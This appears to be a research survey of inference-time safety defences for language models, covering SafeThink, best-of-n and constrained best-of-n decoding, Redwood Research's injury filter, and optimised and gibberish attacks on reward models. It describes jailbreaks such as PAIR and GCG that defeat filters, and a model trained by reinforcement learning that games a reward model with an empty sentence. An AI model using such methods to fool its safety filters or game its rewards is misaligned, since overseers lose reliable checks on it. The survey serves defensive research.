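To test selection, Ghosal and colleagues stopped the model partway through its reasoning about an attacked prompt. They drew k candidates for the next reasoning step, scored each with a safety model and kept the safest. Scores ranged from −1 to 1, with 0 as the threshold for an acceptable step. On all three models (R1-Onevision, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1), the selected step still scored below the threshold with 20 candidates. When they added the phrase "Wait, think safely" before drawing candidates, two were enough to cross the threshold.

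Ghosal and colleagues describe the probability of a safe step without the phrase as close to zero, but 20 draws can't establish that. If the typical reasoning step had no acceptable continuation among 20, its safe share could still be as high as 3.4%. About 90 draws would then give a 95% chance of finding a safe step, which would take a lot of computation but is possible. If the share were one in a million, no realistic number of draws would be enough. The experiment shows that best-of-20 fails, but leaves open whether best-of-200 would too.

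The loss of coverage also can't affect every attacked prompt. The main tests used the same rule as Immune's, which counts an attack as successful if any of three answers is harmful. An attack success rate of 69.07% therefore means that R1-Onevision gave three safe answers to each of the other 31% of Hades requests. Safe answers probably remain common for some requests and nearly disappear for others, or disappear only after the reasoning becomes harmful. Best-of-n would be useful for the first group of requests but nearly useless for the second.

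A separate experiment with VLAA-Thinker suggests that choosing the highest-scoring answer has little value even when acceptable answers are available. Ghosal and colleagues generated 20 answers to each of 500 prompts from JailbreakV-28K and had GPT-4 judge whether they were safe. The proportion of safe answers rose steeply as the reward approached the threshold, then levelled off at around 90%. A decoder could therefore pick at random among the answers above the threshold and be almost as safe as with best-of-n.

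### How a short phrase restores safe candidates

SafeThink monitors the model's reasoning with Llama Guard 3. It intervenes only when a proposed step takes the score below 0. It then rejects the step, inserts the corrective phrase and samples again, with three candidates in the main tests. Intervening in only the first one to three steps was usually enough, because the model tended to remain safe afterwards.

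Selection and reweighting both start from the distribution p(z|x′), where x′ is the prompt plus the reasoning so far and z is the next step, so best-of-n and soft best-of-n can choose a safe step only if one is sampled from that distribution. SafeThink instead samples from p(z|x′,s), where s is the inserted phrase. The phrase changes the model's context but not its weights, and safe steps can be common in the new distribution even if they were almost absent from the old one.

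Suppose a sampled next step has a 0.001 probability of being safe, and adding the phrase raises this to 0.6. Best-of-20 without the phrase would find a safe step about 2% of the time, while two draws with it would find one 84% of the time. SafeThink also avoids Immune's limit of ten candidate tokens, because the base model recomputes its probabilities over the whole vocabulary once the phrase is added.

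To choose the corrective phrase, Ghosal and colleagues asked GPT-4 to suggest short corrections for unsafe reasoning, then compared how far each one raised the safety score and how much it changed the model's distribution. Phrases that only told the model to think again, without mentioning safety, stayed below the threshold. The chosen phrase raised the score most while changing the distribution relatively little. The examples used for this selection were held out from the test but came from the same four benchmarks, so the phrase could still suit these kinds of attack better than others.

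The main tests covered six open models: R1-Onevision, OpenVLThinker, VLAA-Thinker, Vision-R1, LlamaV-o1 and LLaVA-CoT. The four benchmarks were JailbreakV-28K, Hades, FigStep and MM-SafetyBench. GPT-4 judged the responses and counted harmful content in either the reasoning or the answer.

| Benchmark | Model | No defence | SafeThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakV-28K | LlamaV-o1 | 63.33 | 5.74 |
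| Hades | R1-Onevision | 69.07 | 5.65 |
| Hades | OpenVLThinker | 66.7 | 2.2 |
| FigStep | OpenVLThinker | 49.2 | 4.4 |
| MM-SafetyBench | Vision-R1 | 59.64 | 2.84 |
| MM-SafetyBench | LLaVA-CoT | 58.14 | 7.91 |

*Attack success rate in per cent, for some of the largest improvements on each benchmark.*

These figures are unlikely to depend on one particular classifier. The judge was unrelated to the reward model, and replacing Llama Guard 3 with Qwen-Guard-3 gave similar results, including 5.1% for R1-Onevision on Hades. SafeThink also had little effect on accuracy or response time. Over five of the models, average accuracy on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, was 63.51% without SafeThink and 63.46% with it. SafeThink added at most about 0.6 seconds to response times.

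The competing method ZS-SafePath places a fixed safety phrase at the start of every line of reasoning. Across the same five models, it reduced average attack success from 44.01% to 31.75%. SafeThink reduced it to 5.30%, so a safety phrase alone is not enough. SafeThink's advantage may come from inserting its phrase where the reasoning goes wrong, or from rejecting the unsafe step and sampling a new one. The main comparison doesn't separate these effects.

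Few of the attacks came from an optimiser. The prompts in JailbreakV-28K, FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, which the Immune tests also used, did not. Hades includes images that a program has altered to make harmful answers more likely, alongside ordinary generated images and pictures of text. But Hades dates from 2024 and R1-Onevision from 2025, so the altered images were presumably optimised on other models. None of the tests involved a search against SafeThink. An adaptive attacker could look for prompts on which the phrase no longer makes safe steps common, or on which Llama Guard 3 gives harmful reasoning a score above 0.

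### PAIR against best-of-8

In an April preprint, *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) did run an optimised attack, PAIR, on small models that used best-of-n. The models had learned to reason about safety by imitating a larger model's written reasoning. They found that the models were often inconsistent. On many prompts that produced a harmful answer at the first attempt, more than half of eight answers were safe. Best-of-n should do well here if its score separates the safe answers from the harmful ones.

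Pathmanathan and Huang scored answers without a reward model, by comparing the trained model with the version from before it learned to reason about safety. Both versions read the prompt and the finished answer, and the score is how similar their internal states are at the last token. Harmful answers tended to produce more similar states, as if the model had fallen back on its old behaviour, so the decoder draws eight answers and returns the one with the lowest similarity.

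This lowered attack success on three fixed sets of harmful prompts by 28%, 31% and 35% relative to a single answer, averaged over 42 combinations of larger and smaller models. It also reduced performance on two ordinary benchmarks, by 8% and 11%. The effect depended heavily on the score used to choose the answer. Choosing the answer in which the model was most confident, which can help in mathematics, increased attack success by 46% to 87%.

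The gain nearly vanished under PAIR, which Pathmanathan and Huang ran for up to eight rounds on a subset of AdvBench.

| Model | Before safety-reasoning training | After training, single answer | After training, best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 88 | 68 | 66 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 68 | 18 | 18 |

*Attack success rate of PAIR in per cent.*

Pathmanathan and Huang correctly present this as evidence that their decoder doesn't undo the protection gained in training. It is also evidence that selection added little or nothing to that protection. Training made a large difference, especially for the Qwen model.

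PAIR's repeated attempts may explain some of the discrepancy with the fixed prompts. Suppose a single attempt succeeds 30% of the time, and best-of-8 reduces this by a third, to 20%. If PAIR can make eight independent attempts and needs only one success, its overall success rate falls from 94% to 83%, a relative reduction of about 12%. PAIR also rewrites its prompt after each failure, so later attempts may be more effective than the first.

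The test was small, however. All the rates are even percentages, which would fit 50 requests, so the change from 68% to 66% may reflect a single request. A sample of that size could easily miss a reduction of ten points. Pathmanathan and Huang also don't specify whether PAIR received the selected answers as feedback in every round or whether they applied best-of-8 to prompts PAIR had already found. Only the first procedure would be a fully adaptive attack on the decoder. Since the score came from internal similarity, the result also doesn't show how best-of-8 would perform with a good safety classifier.

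## Constrained best-of-n: how ranking amplifies a safety filter's mistakes

Most of the decoders discussed so far use a single score both to keep answers safe and to choose which safe answer to return. A developer who also cares about helpfulness may prefer to use a safety classifier to discard unsafe answers and a separate reward model to pick the best of the rest. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) analyse this arrangement, which they call constrained best-of-n, in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*.

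1. The base model draws N answers independently.
2. The safety classifier, acting as a filter, gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. The program discards every answer that scores below a threshold b.
3. The reward model scores the survivors, and the program returns the one with the highest reward. If nothing survives, it gives a fixed response such as a refusal.

In the third step, the reward model ranks only the answers that the filter has approved. No filter is perfect, so some of these answers may be unsafe, and the reward model may rank them above the safe ones. Wachi and colleagues use the term *safety hacking* for cases where the returned answer has passed the filter but is unsafe.

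### Contamination and amplification

Two things have to go wrong. The first is *contamination*, meaning that some unsafe answers pass the filter. Let κ be the unsafe share of the answers that pass. In a toy example from the paper, 39% of the base model's answers are safe and pass, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the filter correctly rejects the other 60%, so κ = 1/40 = 0.025.

If the program picked a survivor at random, that survivor would be unsafe 2.5% of the time, however many answers the program drew. *Amplification* is any increase above 2.5%, and it comes from the ranking. It occurs only if the two models' mistakes coincide. If the reward scores of safe and unsafe survivors followed the same distribution, every survivor would have the same chance of ranking first, and the winner would still be unsafe 2.5% of the time.

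In the toy example, safe survivors have a true reward of 0.8 and unsafe ones 0.2, so a perfect reward model would always rank safe answers higher. The learned reward adds random error, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe answers and 1.0 for unsafe ones. At N = 8,192, the best of about 3,200 safe survivors scores about 1.5, while the best of only about 80 unsafe survivors scores about 2.6.

Sampling more answers made constrained best-of-n's output both less safe and less useful. As N rose from 1 to 8,192, the share of trials that returned an unsafe answer rose from 2.3% to 99.96%, and the average true reward fell from 0.79 to 0.20.

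Wachi and colleagues also changed one condition at a time. When both groups had the same error, the failure rate fell to zero by N = 32 because the safe answers kept their natural advantage. When the standard deviation for unsafe answers was 0.6, the failure rate at N = 8,192 was 69.7%. A large N is therefore dangerous only if unsafe survivors have the heavier *upper tail*, meaning they are more likely than safe ones to get extremely high scores.

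### Bounds for a given number of draws

For a reward level t, let a(t) be the probability that a single draw is a safe survivor with a reward above t, and let u(t) be the same probability for an unsafe survivor. For any t, the probability of safety hacking is at least

(1 − a(t))^N − (1 − a(t) − u(t))^N.

The probability that none of the N draws is a safe survivor above t is (1 − a(t))^N. This includes cases in which no survivor of either kind is above t, which have probability (1 − a(t) − u(t))^N. Subtracting those leaves the cases in which at least one unsafe survivor is above t and no safe one is. The unsafe survivor then has a higher reward than every safe one, so the program must return an unsafe answer. The difference is only a lower bound on the probability of returning an unsafe answer, because an unsafe survivor can also win when some safe survivors score above t.

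In the simplest case, no safe answer scores above t, but each draw has a 1% chance of being an unsafe answer that passes the filter and scores above t. The bound becomes 1 − 0.99^N, which is about 0.63 at N = 100 and 0.99 at N = 500.

If safe answers can also score above t, a fixed t isn't enough to show that failure stays likely as N grows. Suppose a(t) is 0.001 and u(t) is 0.01. The bound is 0.57 at N = 100 and 0.60 at N = 500, but only 0.007 at N = 5,000, because by then a safe answer above t has almost certainly been drawn. So t has to rise with N. Wachi and colleagues prove that failure becomes certain in the limit if some rising sequence of levels makes N · a(t) shrink to zero while N · u(t) grows without limit. This holds, for instance, when the reward errors follow bell curves and the curve for unsafe survivors is wider, no matter how rare those survivors are.

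The upper bound uses the opposite event. For any reward level s, the probability of safety hacking is at most

1 − (1 − u(s))^N + (1 − u(s) − a(s))^N.

The program is certain to return a safe answer if at least one safe survivor scores above s and no unsafe survivor does. The formula is 1 minus the probability of that event. If 30% of draws are safe survivors above s and 0.1% are unsafe ones, the failure probability at N = 16 is at most 0.019. In principle, a developer could estimate both tails from a labelled sample of answers and check how many draws are safe to take. For large N this requires a large sample, because the result depends on rare, extreme scores.

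### Why small average errors don't prevent it

Developers usually judge a safety classifier or reward model by its average error. Wachi and colleagues construct a case in which both models have tiny average errors and constrained best-of-n still fails. The base model has only two possible answers, one safe and one unsafe. It gives the unsafe answer with probability ε, and that answer scores just high enough to pass the safety filter. The reward model rates it slightly above the safe answer.

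If ε = 0.001, b = 0.95 and the excess reward is 0.1, the filter's root-mean-square error is 0.03 and the reward model's is 0.003. These errors are small because both models are exactly right about the answer that the base model gives 99.9% of the time. But the unsafe answer wins if it appears even once in N draws, so the failure probability is 1 − 0.999^N, which reaches 95% at about 3,000 draws.

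A low average error in the filter limits contamination. An unsafe answer with a true safety of 0 has to score at least b to pass, which means an error of at least b. If the filter's average squared error is e² and an answer passes with probability q, then κ is at most e² ÷ (b²q). With an e of 0.1 and 80% of answers passing, contamination is below 1.4%. Nothing comparable limits amplification, because a reward model can have a small average error while its largest overestimates still fall on the unsafe answers that pass.

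Raising the threshold b from 0.5 to a stricter 0.95 lowers this limit on contamination by a factor of only 3.6 if q stays the same. It also makes the limit on how often the filter wrongly rejects safe answers, e² ÷ (1 − b)², 100 times looser.

### Constrained pessimistic sampling

The proposed remedy keeps the filter but samples from the responses that pass it, instead of always choosing the one with the highest reward. The program clips each surviving response's reward to a fixed range, then draws one response using the weights w = max{0, (r − λ)/β} from Huang and colleagues' pessimistic sampling. These weights now average 1 over the surviving responses only.

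Suppose four answers survive, with rewards of 1, 1, 2 and 4, and β is 2. Then λ is 0, and the weights are 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2. If the answer with a reward of 4 is unsafe, constrained best-of-n always returns it, whereas constrained pessimistic sampling returns it with probability 50%. Raising β to 4 lowers that probability to 37.5%.

These weights give the best trade-off between a high reward and a low chi-squared divergence from the filtered base distribution. The chi-squared divergence, D, is the average of (w − 1)² over the filtered distribution, so it is 0 when every survivor keeps its original probability, and a few very large weights make it grow quickly. For any sampler that reweights the survivors, Wachi and colleagues prove that

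|P(unsafe) − κ| ≤ √(D · κ(1 − κ)).

Reweighting can make unsafe answers more likely only if their average weight is above 1. The change in their probability is the covariance between an answer's weight and whether the answer is unsafe. This covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, which are √D for the weight and √(κ(1 − κ)) for whether the answer is unsafe.

For constrained pessimistic sampling, D is at most S/β, where S is the width of the clipping range. The probability of returning an unsafe answer is therefore at most

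κ + √((S/β) · κ(1 − κ)),

which doesn't depend on N.

In the toy example, with S = 4 and β = 1, the limit is 34%. The measured failure rate was far lower, between 1.5% and 2.4% at every N. This is slightly below the 2.5% contamination because unsafe survivors had a lower average learned reward than safe ones, and only the extreme rewards were misleading. At N = 8,192, smaller values of β raised the failure rate to 4.2% (β = 0.1) and 15.2% (β = 0.02).

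One step in the paper's proof gives a better guarantee when contamination is low. No weight can exceed 1 + S/β, so the probability of an unsafe answer is at most (1 + S/β) · κ, which is 12.5% in the toy example. A quantilizer gives the same kind of cap, but relative to the base model's distribution instead of the filtered one.

Soft best-of-n applied to the survivors also has a limit that doesn't depend on N, because the divergence theorem covers any reweighting. With exponential weights, D can reach about 5,500 when S/β is 10, compared with 10 for linear weights, but a developer can lower it by choosing a larger β. When S/β is 2.4, no exponential weight is more than 11 times another, so no answer can become more than 11 times as likely. Linear weights have the same cap when S/β is 10. A fixed cap therefore seems to matter more than the exact shape of the weights.

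The cap limits how much the reward can improve helpfulness. Wachi and colleagues point out that a developer could avoid amplification completely by ignoring the reward, and a large β comes close to that. The sampler then picks almost at random among the responses that pass the filter, so drawing N responses adds little helpfulness.

### Tests with language models

The language-model experiments compare best-of-n and a weighted sampler on the same answers with the same filter, which makes them the closest published comparison of the two approaches on safety. Wachi and colleagues took harmful requests from JailbreakBench, HarmBench and AdvBench, removed duplicates, and kept 714 for testing and 179 for calibration. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, generated 256 answers of up to 512 tokens for each request. Llama Guard 3 8B filtered the answers, with a threshold of 0.95 on its estimated probability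 that an answer was safe.

The main reward model was Beaver, a 7-billion-parameter model from Peking University. Constrained pessimistic sampling used β = 1. A third method picked at random from the answers that passed the safety filter. The number of draws ran from 1 to 256 in powers of two, and the researchers averaged each result over 100 random orderings of the answers. A separate classifier from HarmBench labelled the returned answers as safe or unsafe.

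The table gives the results for constrained best-of-n. All rates leave out requests for which no answer survived.

| Filter and reward model | Unsafe, N = 1 | Unsafe, N = 256 | No safe survivor, N = 256 | Safe survivor outscored, N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, Beaver | 9.1 | 13.4 | 1.6 | 11.7 |
| Llama Guard, Skywork | 9.1 | 6.8 | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 12.1 | 14.8 | 1.0 | 13.8 |

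*Per cent. The last two columns divide the unsafe answers at N = 256 by cause and don't always add up exactly because of rounding.*

With Llama Guard and Beaver, the failure rate rose by almost half as N increased from 1 to 256. In nearly all the failures at N = 256, a safe answer had passed the filter, but the reward model ranked an unsafe one above it. Only 1.6% of requests had unsafe answers but no safe ones among those that passed. The failure rate of constrained pessimistic sampling stayed closer to that of choosing at random among the answers that passed.

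As N increased, Beaver's own scores for the returned answers rose, but scores from the language model gpt-5-mini fell. That model gave 1 to safe answers that fully met a legitimate request and 0 to unsafe or useless answers.

Replacing Beaver with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B reversed the trend, although the answers, the filter's decisions and the safety labels were the same. Constrained best-of-n became safer as N grew, and at N = 256 it gave fewer unsafe answers than constrained pessimistic sampling (6.8% against 8.7%). With about 700 requests, each rate has a standard error of roughly one percentage point, so the gap may be partly chance. The direction makes sense, though, because among the answers that passed the filter, Skywork's rewards had a heavier upper tail for safe answers than for unsafe ones, so following the reward more closely favoured safe answers.

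The weighted sampler thus reduced the effect of the ranking, whether helpful or harmful. It limited the damage when the reward model tended to rank unsafe answers first, but lost some of the benefit when the reward model tended to rank safe ones first. A developer who knew which kind of reward model they had could choose a decoding method accordingly, so the weighted sampler is mainly useful to developers who don't know.

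Beaver's behaviour is unsurprising given its training. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to rank pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained Beaver's reward model on the helpfulness rankings alone. In one of their examples, a user asks how to become a serial killer, and the answer that complies counts as more helpful than the refusal because it follows the instruction more completely. Dai and colleagues trained a second model, the cost model, on the harmlessness rankings and intended the two to be used together. In the constrained best-of-n experiments, Llama Guard in effect replaces the cost model.

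*BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced the separate rankings, found that a helpfulness reward was "not significantly correlated" with whether an answer was safe. This doesn't rule out a problem when a reward model runs after a filter, because a correlation describes scores across the whole range. Best-of-256 depends on the very top scores, where Beaver favoured unsafe answers that had passed the filter.

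Unlike Beaver, the Skywork reward models are general-purpose preference models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) attributes the series' performance largely to carefully selected training data. It reports strong results on RewardBench v2, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model can pick the best of several answers and includes a safety category. Nobody has established which of these differences from Beaver caused the reversal.

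The result with ShieldGemma, a 2-billion-parameter safety classifier from Google, is weaker evidence of amplification. The failure rate rose by only 2.7 points, and the two rates have standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points. Wachi and colleagues treat the result only as a check that the pattern is similar. They set ShieldGemma's threshold so that it accepted about as many answers to the calibration requests as Llama Guard did (82% compared with 83%).

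However, leaving out requests with no survivors understates the increase. With ShieldGemma, the program refused 14.2% of the time at N = 1 but only 1.3% at N = 256. If those refusals are counted as safe, the share of all requests that received an unsafe answer rose from about 10.4% to 14.6%.

Even at N = 256, only safe answers survived ShieldGemma for 421 of the 705 requests that had any survivors. Another 277 had both safe and unsafe survivors, and Beaver ranked an unsafe one first for 97 of those. The remaining seven had only unsafe survivors.

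The absolute rates depend on the judge, because an answer counts as a failure in these experiments when Llama Guard accepts it and the HarmBench classifier labels it unsafe. The earlier audits found very different accuracies for the HarmBench classifier, so some of the 9.1% at N = 1 may be harmless answers that it mislabelled. If it also tends to mislabel long, detailed answers, and Beaver scores those higher, judge error would grow with N and look like amplification. The falling scores from gpt-5-mini make it less likely that judge error explains the whole increase, but an answer can also score low merely for being unhelpful. Human labels for a few hundred of the returned answers would help settle the question.

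### A penalty instead of a filter

A hard threshold discards information. With b = 0.95, the filter treats an answer with a safety score of 0.951 exactly like one with 0.999, and only the reward decides between them. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) proposes a method called LARA, which combines the two models in a single score:

reward − μ · cost,

where the cost comes from a model of harmfulness and μ is a penalty of zero or more. LARA fits μ on a small calibration set, so that the expected cost stays within a limit chosen in advance. Any reward-guided decoder can then use the combined score, and best-of-n gave the best balance between helpfulness and harmlessness of the decoding methods tested with it.

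The penalty might reduce amplification, because a borderline answer now needs a higher reward to beat a clearly safe one. But a high cost no longer automatically excludes an answer. If μ is 2, an answer with one more unit of cost than another still wins if its reward is more than two units higher. Drawing more answers gives the program more chances to find one like this. The limit also applies to the expected cost over the calibration prompts, and an attacker has no reason to use similar prompts. The calibration sample used for hedging has the same weakness.

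### What an optimised prompt could change

The bounds on safety hacking hold for every prompt, including a jailbreak. But the contamination κ, the pass rate q and the two reward tails all depend on the prompt, which the attacker chooses. The limit for constrained pessimistic sampling, like a quantilizer's guarantee, may therefore be uninformative under attack.

Wachi and colleagues consider a mixture of prompts. If, for at least a share ρ of them, the unsafe survivors have the heavier upper tail in the sense that makes failure certain as N grows, then the average failure probability of constrained best-of-n approaches at least ρ. That share may be small for ordinary users, but an attacker who can recognise such prompts will send only those, which makes ρ effectively 1.

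The experiments don't show how far a jailbreak would move these quantities. The paper calls its test prompts adversarial, but it describes no optimised suffix or other attack added to the harmful requests. Llama Guard accepted about 83% of the answers to the calibration requests. Even if every answer it rejected was unsafe, at most about a quarter of all Qwen's answers, accepted or rejected, were unsafe. Successful GCG prompts can produce a much higher share of unsafe answers.

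A higher share of unsafe answers raises contamination even if the prompt doesn't affect the filter's accuracy. Suppose the filter accepts 95% of safe answers and 2% of unsafe ones, and the program returns a random accepted answer, or a refusal if there are none.

| Unsafe share of base model's answers | Share that passes the filter | Unsafe share of survivors | Returns unsafe answer, N = 1 | N = 16 | N = 256 |
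|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.029 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.68 |
| 0.999 | 0.021 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.95 |

*Probabilities for a filter with fixed accuracy and no ranking by reward.*

In the last row, nearly every answer that passes the filter is unsafe, because safe answers are now rarer than unsafe ones that the filter passes by mistake. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found the same effect in mathematics. Human experts re-marked solutions that an automatic checker had accepted, and the share of wrongly accepted solutions increased with the number of attempts the model had needed to get one accepted.

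The table also shows that when a decoder can refuse, drawing more answers to a strongly attacked prompt mostly gives the filter more chances to make a mistake. With one draw, the filter blocks 98% of unsafe answers on any prompt, and the program refuses. With 256 draws, at least one answer is likely to pass the filter. The usual argument for extra draws is that one of them may be safe, which helps a decoder that must return one of its draws, but a decoder that can refuse already has a safe response.

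Constrained pessimistic sampling does nothing about this, since it starts from the same contaminated set. With S/β = 4, its cap of five times κ stops being informative once a fifth of the survivors are unsafe, and the second row is already close to that point. A program that refused unless at least 8 of 16 answers passed the filter might do more. Only 11% of answers pass on a prompt like the one in the second row, so the program would respond to it about once in 7,000 attempts. Nearly all the answers to a harmless request should pass, but the program would also refuse a harmless request if the filter rejected most of its answers.

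That check fails against a prompt that makes the filter less accurate. If the filter accepted 30% of unsafe answers instead of 2%, contamination in the second row would rise from 16% to 74%. Such a prompt is plausible because the filter's score, like the reward, can depend on the prompt as well as the answer, and people have long attacked scoring models. Running the filter several times and taking a majority vote would help only against random mistakes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) points out that repeated checks of the same answer are not independent. A majority vote of three checks lowers the acceptance rate of a particular unsafe answer from 20% to 10%, but if the filter already accepts the answer 90% of the time, the vote raises the rate to 97%. An optimiser would look for prompts that lead to unsafe answers the filter usually accepts.

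Weighted sampling has a clear advantage only against attacks on the reward tails. Suppose a prompt doesn't affect the filter or the pass rate, with 80% of answers passing and 2% of those unsafe, but makes the reward model score every unsafe answer that passes above every safe one. Constrained best-of-256 then returns an unsafe answer 98% of the time, while constrained pessimistic sampling with S/β = 4 does so at most 10% of the time. Clipping matters here because an attacker gains nothing more by pushing a reward past the top of the range. Exponential weighting without clipping doesn't have that protection.

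An optimised prompt could also undo the favourable result with Skywork. On 714 plain requests, safe answers that passed the filter had a heavier tail than unsafe ones, but nobody has checked whether this holds after an optimiser adds a suffix. One could test this for a static attack, with the original experiment's models and methods, by running GCG against Qwen, filtering 256 answers to each attacked request and comparing the two tails.

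Standard GCG does not account for the filter or the reward model, so it would probably act mainly by making safe answers rarer. PAIR can attack the whole pipeline without modification, and would stop only when an unsafe answer had passed the filter and then been selected by the ranking or the weighted draw. Twenty PAIR queries against constrained best-of-16 would require the base model to generate 320 answers, which the developer would pay for.

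## Redwood Research's injury filter and attacks on reward models

In 2022, a year before GCG appeared, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research built a filter and paid people to defeat it. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), the system was given three sentences of a story and had to write a fourth in which nobody suffers a new injury. Injuries stood in for any failure that a developer can't tolerate even once, and people without special training could recognise them.

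Redwood Research's system used a generator with 2.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on fan fiction, to propose one sentence at a time. A classifier with 304 million parameters estimated the probability that each sentence described an injury, and the system returned the first sentence whose probability was below a threshold. No reward model ranked the accepted sentences, so ranking couldn't amplify the filter's mistakes as it does in constrained best-of-n.

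### A filter as an all-or-nothing reward

Filtering of this kind samples from a reward-weighted distribution with only two possible rewards. An accepted answer has a reward of 0 and a rejected one a reward of minus infinity. The exponential weights are then 1 and 0, whatever the value of β, and the probability of each accepted answer becomes

p(y|x) ÷ a(x),

where a(x) is the probability that the classifier accepts an answer to prompt x.

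Drawing answers until the classifier accepts one produces exactly this distribution. It doesn't require calculating a(x), and it takes 1/a(x) draws on average. Best-of-n with the same reward, choosing at random among ties, gives the same distribution whenever the classifier accepts at least one of the n answers. With an all-or-nothing reward, weighted sampling and best-of-n are therefore practically the same method, and their results depend on which answers the classifier accepts and how often the base model writes them.

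Ziegler and colleagues were able to use a very strict threshold with little loss of quality. The system rejected any sentence with an estimated injury probability above about 0.2%, which discarded roughly a quarter of the harmless ones. Human raters still preferred the filtered sentences to unfiltered ones about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. Stories have many acceptable continuations, so such a strict filter may not suit other tasks.

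On ordinary text, this threshold provided nearly all the protection. Without a filter, 2.4% of the generator's sentences described an injury. The first classifier, before any adversarial training, reduced this to an estimated 0.003%. The final classifier's rate was 0.002%, but the difference means little because each classifier missed two of the 2,447 injurious sentences in the test set.

### Three rounds of attack

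Adversarial training means finding inputs on which a model fails, adding them to its training data and training it again. Ziegler and colleagues did this in three rounds, each against a classifier trained on the failures found in earlier rounds.

1. Contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand, trying to describe injuries that the classifier would score as safe.
2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased the handwritten examples, which produced another 12,514.
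3. Contractors produced 4,904 more with an editing tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements.

Other people then labelled every example, because many of the attempts didn't describe an injury. Only 21% of the paraphrases did, compared with 62% of the examples from the editing tool.

Adversarial training doubled the time contractors needed for a successful attack. The average rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it, although the 44-minute figure is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 31 to 67).

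Redwood Research estimated that finding one failure of the first classifier by labelling random sentences would take 30,000 sentences and cost about $10,000. A contractor using the tool took 13 minutes to find one, at a cost of about $8. Most of that gap comes from searching deliberately, since contractors without the tool needed only seven minutes more. A failure rate of three in 100,000 on ordinary text is therefore a poor guide to how long a filter will withstand someone trying to defeat it.

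Old attacks also made the final classifier look stronger than it was. It caught most of the examples that contractors had written against earlier classifiers, but they could still write new ones in 26 minutes. Static attacks likewise make language models look more robust than adaptive attacks do.

### Redwood's later assessment

In September 2022, Redwood Research published a more modest account of the project. The team had aimed to build a system that, as far as it could tell, never produced text describing an injury, and the result fell well short. The team also regretted the tone of its first announcement, which it considered too positive.

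The final classifier still missed some blatant injuries. In about 40 minutes, one researcher used the editing tool to write a passage that explicitly described a character's violent death. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of injury, low enough to pass. Contractors had been told to push the score as low as possible while keeping some injury in the text, so most of their examples were borderline, such as a hint that someone had died earlier. The training data therefore contained few blatant failures.

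The doubled attack time may also overstate the improvement. Redwood suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise features of text from these particular attacks, without getting better at detecting injuries in general. Even after training on examples from the editing tool, the classifier gave more than 99% of held-out ones an injury probability below 50%, although people had labelled most such examples as injurious.

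These results leave open whether adversarial training can work. The classifier was small, and the team updated it only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks, so contractors could keep reusing the same tricks. Redwood thought more frequent retraining would have forced contractors to find new ones.

### Optimised tokens

Later work used optimisers instead of contractors to find attacks. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested three *process reward models*, which score each step of a mathematical solution instead of only the finished answer. They took eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and used the reward model's gradients to search for added tokens that would raise the scores. They then tried the same tokens on eight flawed solutions to other problems.

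| Reward model | Original solutions | With 100 added tokens | Other solutions | With the same 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 0.237 | 0.954 | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork 7B | 0.287 | 0.346 | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.658 | 0.437 | 0.287 | 0.245 |

*Average score of flawed solutions, before and after the attack.*

The tokens contained no new mathematics, yet they raised the smallest model's scores almost to the maximum, and they worked nearly as well on problems that were not used in the search. The larger Skywork model's scores barely moved.

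The Qwen result is harder to interpret. The optimiser was trying to raise the score, but the score fell from 0.658 to 0.437, so it found no tokens that did better than leaving the solutions unchanged. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that this happened because the Qwen model scores a solution by its worst step, so raising one step's score doesn't help if another's falls. The attack also placed the tokens after the solution for Skywork but between the question and the solution for Qwen, because text after the first wrong step wouldn't affect Qwen's score. The comparison therefore reflects differences in the attack as well as in the models.

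A second attack shows that the Qwen reward model isn't robust in general. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small language model by reinforcement learning, using only the reward model's score as the reward. Within 100 training steps, the language model earned a perfect score from the Qwen reward model by writing one empty introductory sentence and no mathematics, with 0% accuracy. With Skywork 1.5B as the reward model, the score rose above 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded about 4%. One failed search is therefore weak evidence that a scorer is safe, because another kind of search may succeed easily.

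### High scores for meaningless text

Redwood had been doubtful about training a language model to attack the filter. If the attacker and the classifier start from the same pretrained model, it argued, they should know roughly the same things, so the classifier should recognise any injury that the attacker can reliably describe. (It later said that it no longer completely stood by this part of its post.)

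Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, got around that argument with an attacker that didn't need to write anything meaningful. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model whose output went through a fixed scrambling of its vocabulary before the reward model scored it. The attacker needed only these scores, not the reward model's weights or gradients. In one version, both the attacker and the reward model were based on Llama 3.1 8B.

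The main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model that made constrained best-of-n safer in the experiments by Wachi and colleagues. On 100 ordinary prompts, answers from GPT-5 received an average reward of 17.48. Meaningless text from the two versions of the attack averaged 33.64 and 43.78, and beat the GPT-5 answer in 97.6% and 100% of cases respectively. Random tokens averaged −3.42 and never beat the GPT-5 answer. A search can therefore find nonsense that the reward model scores highly, even though it doesn't score nonsense highly in general.

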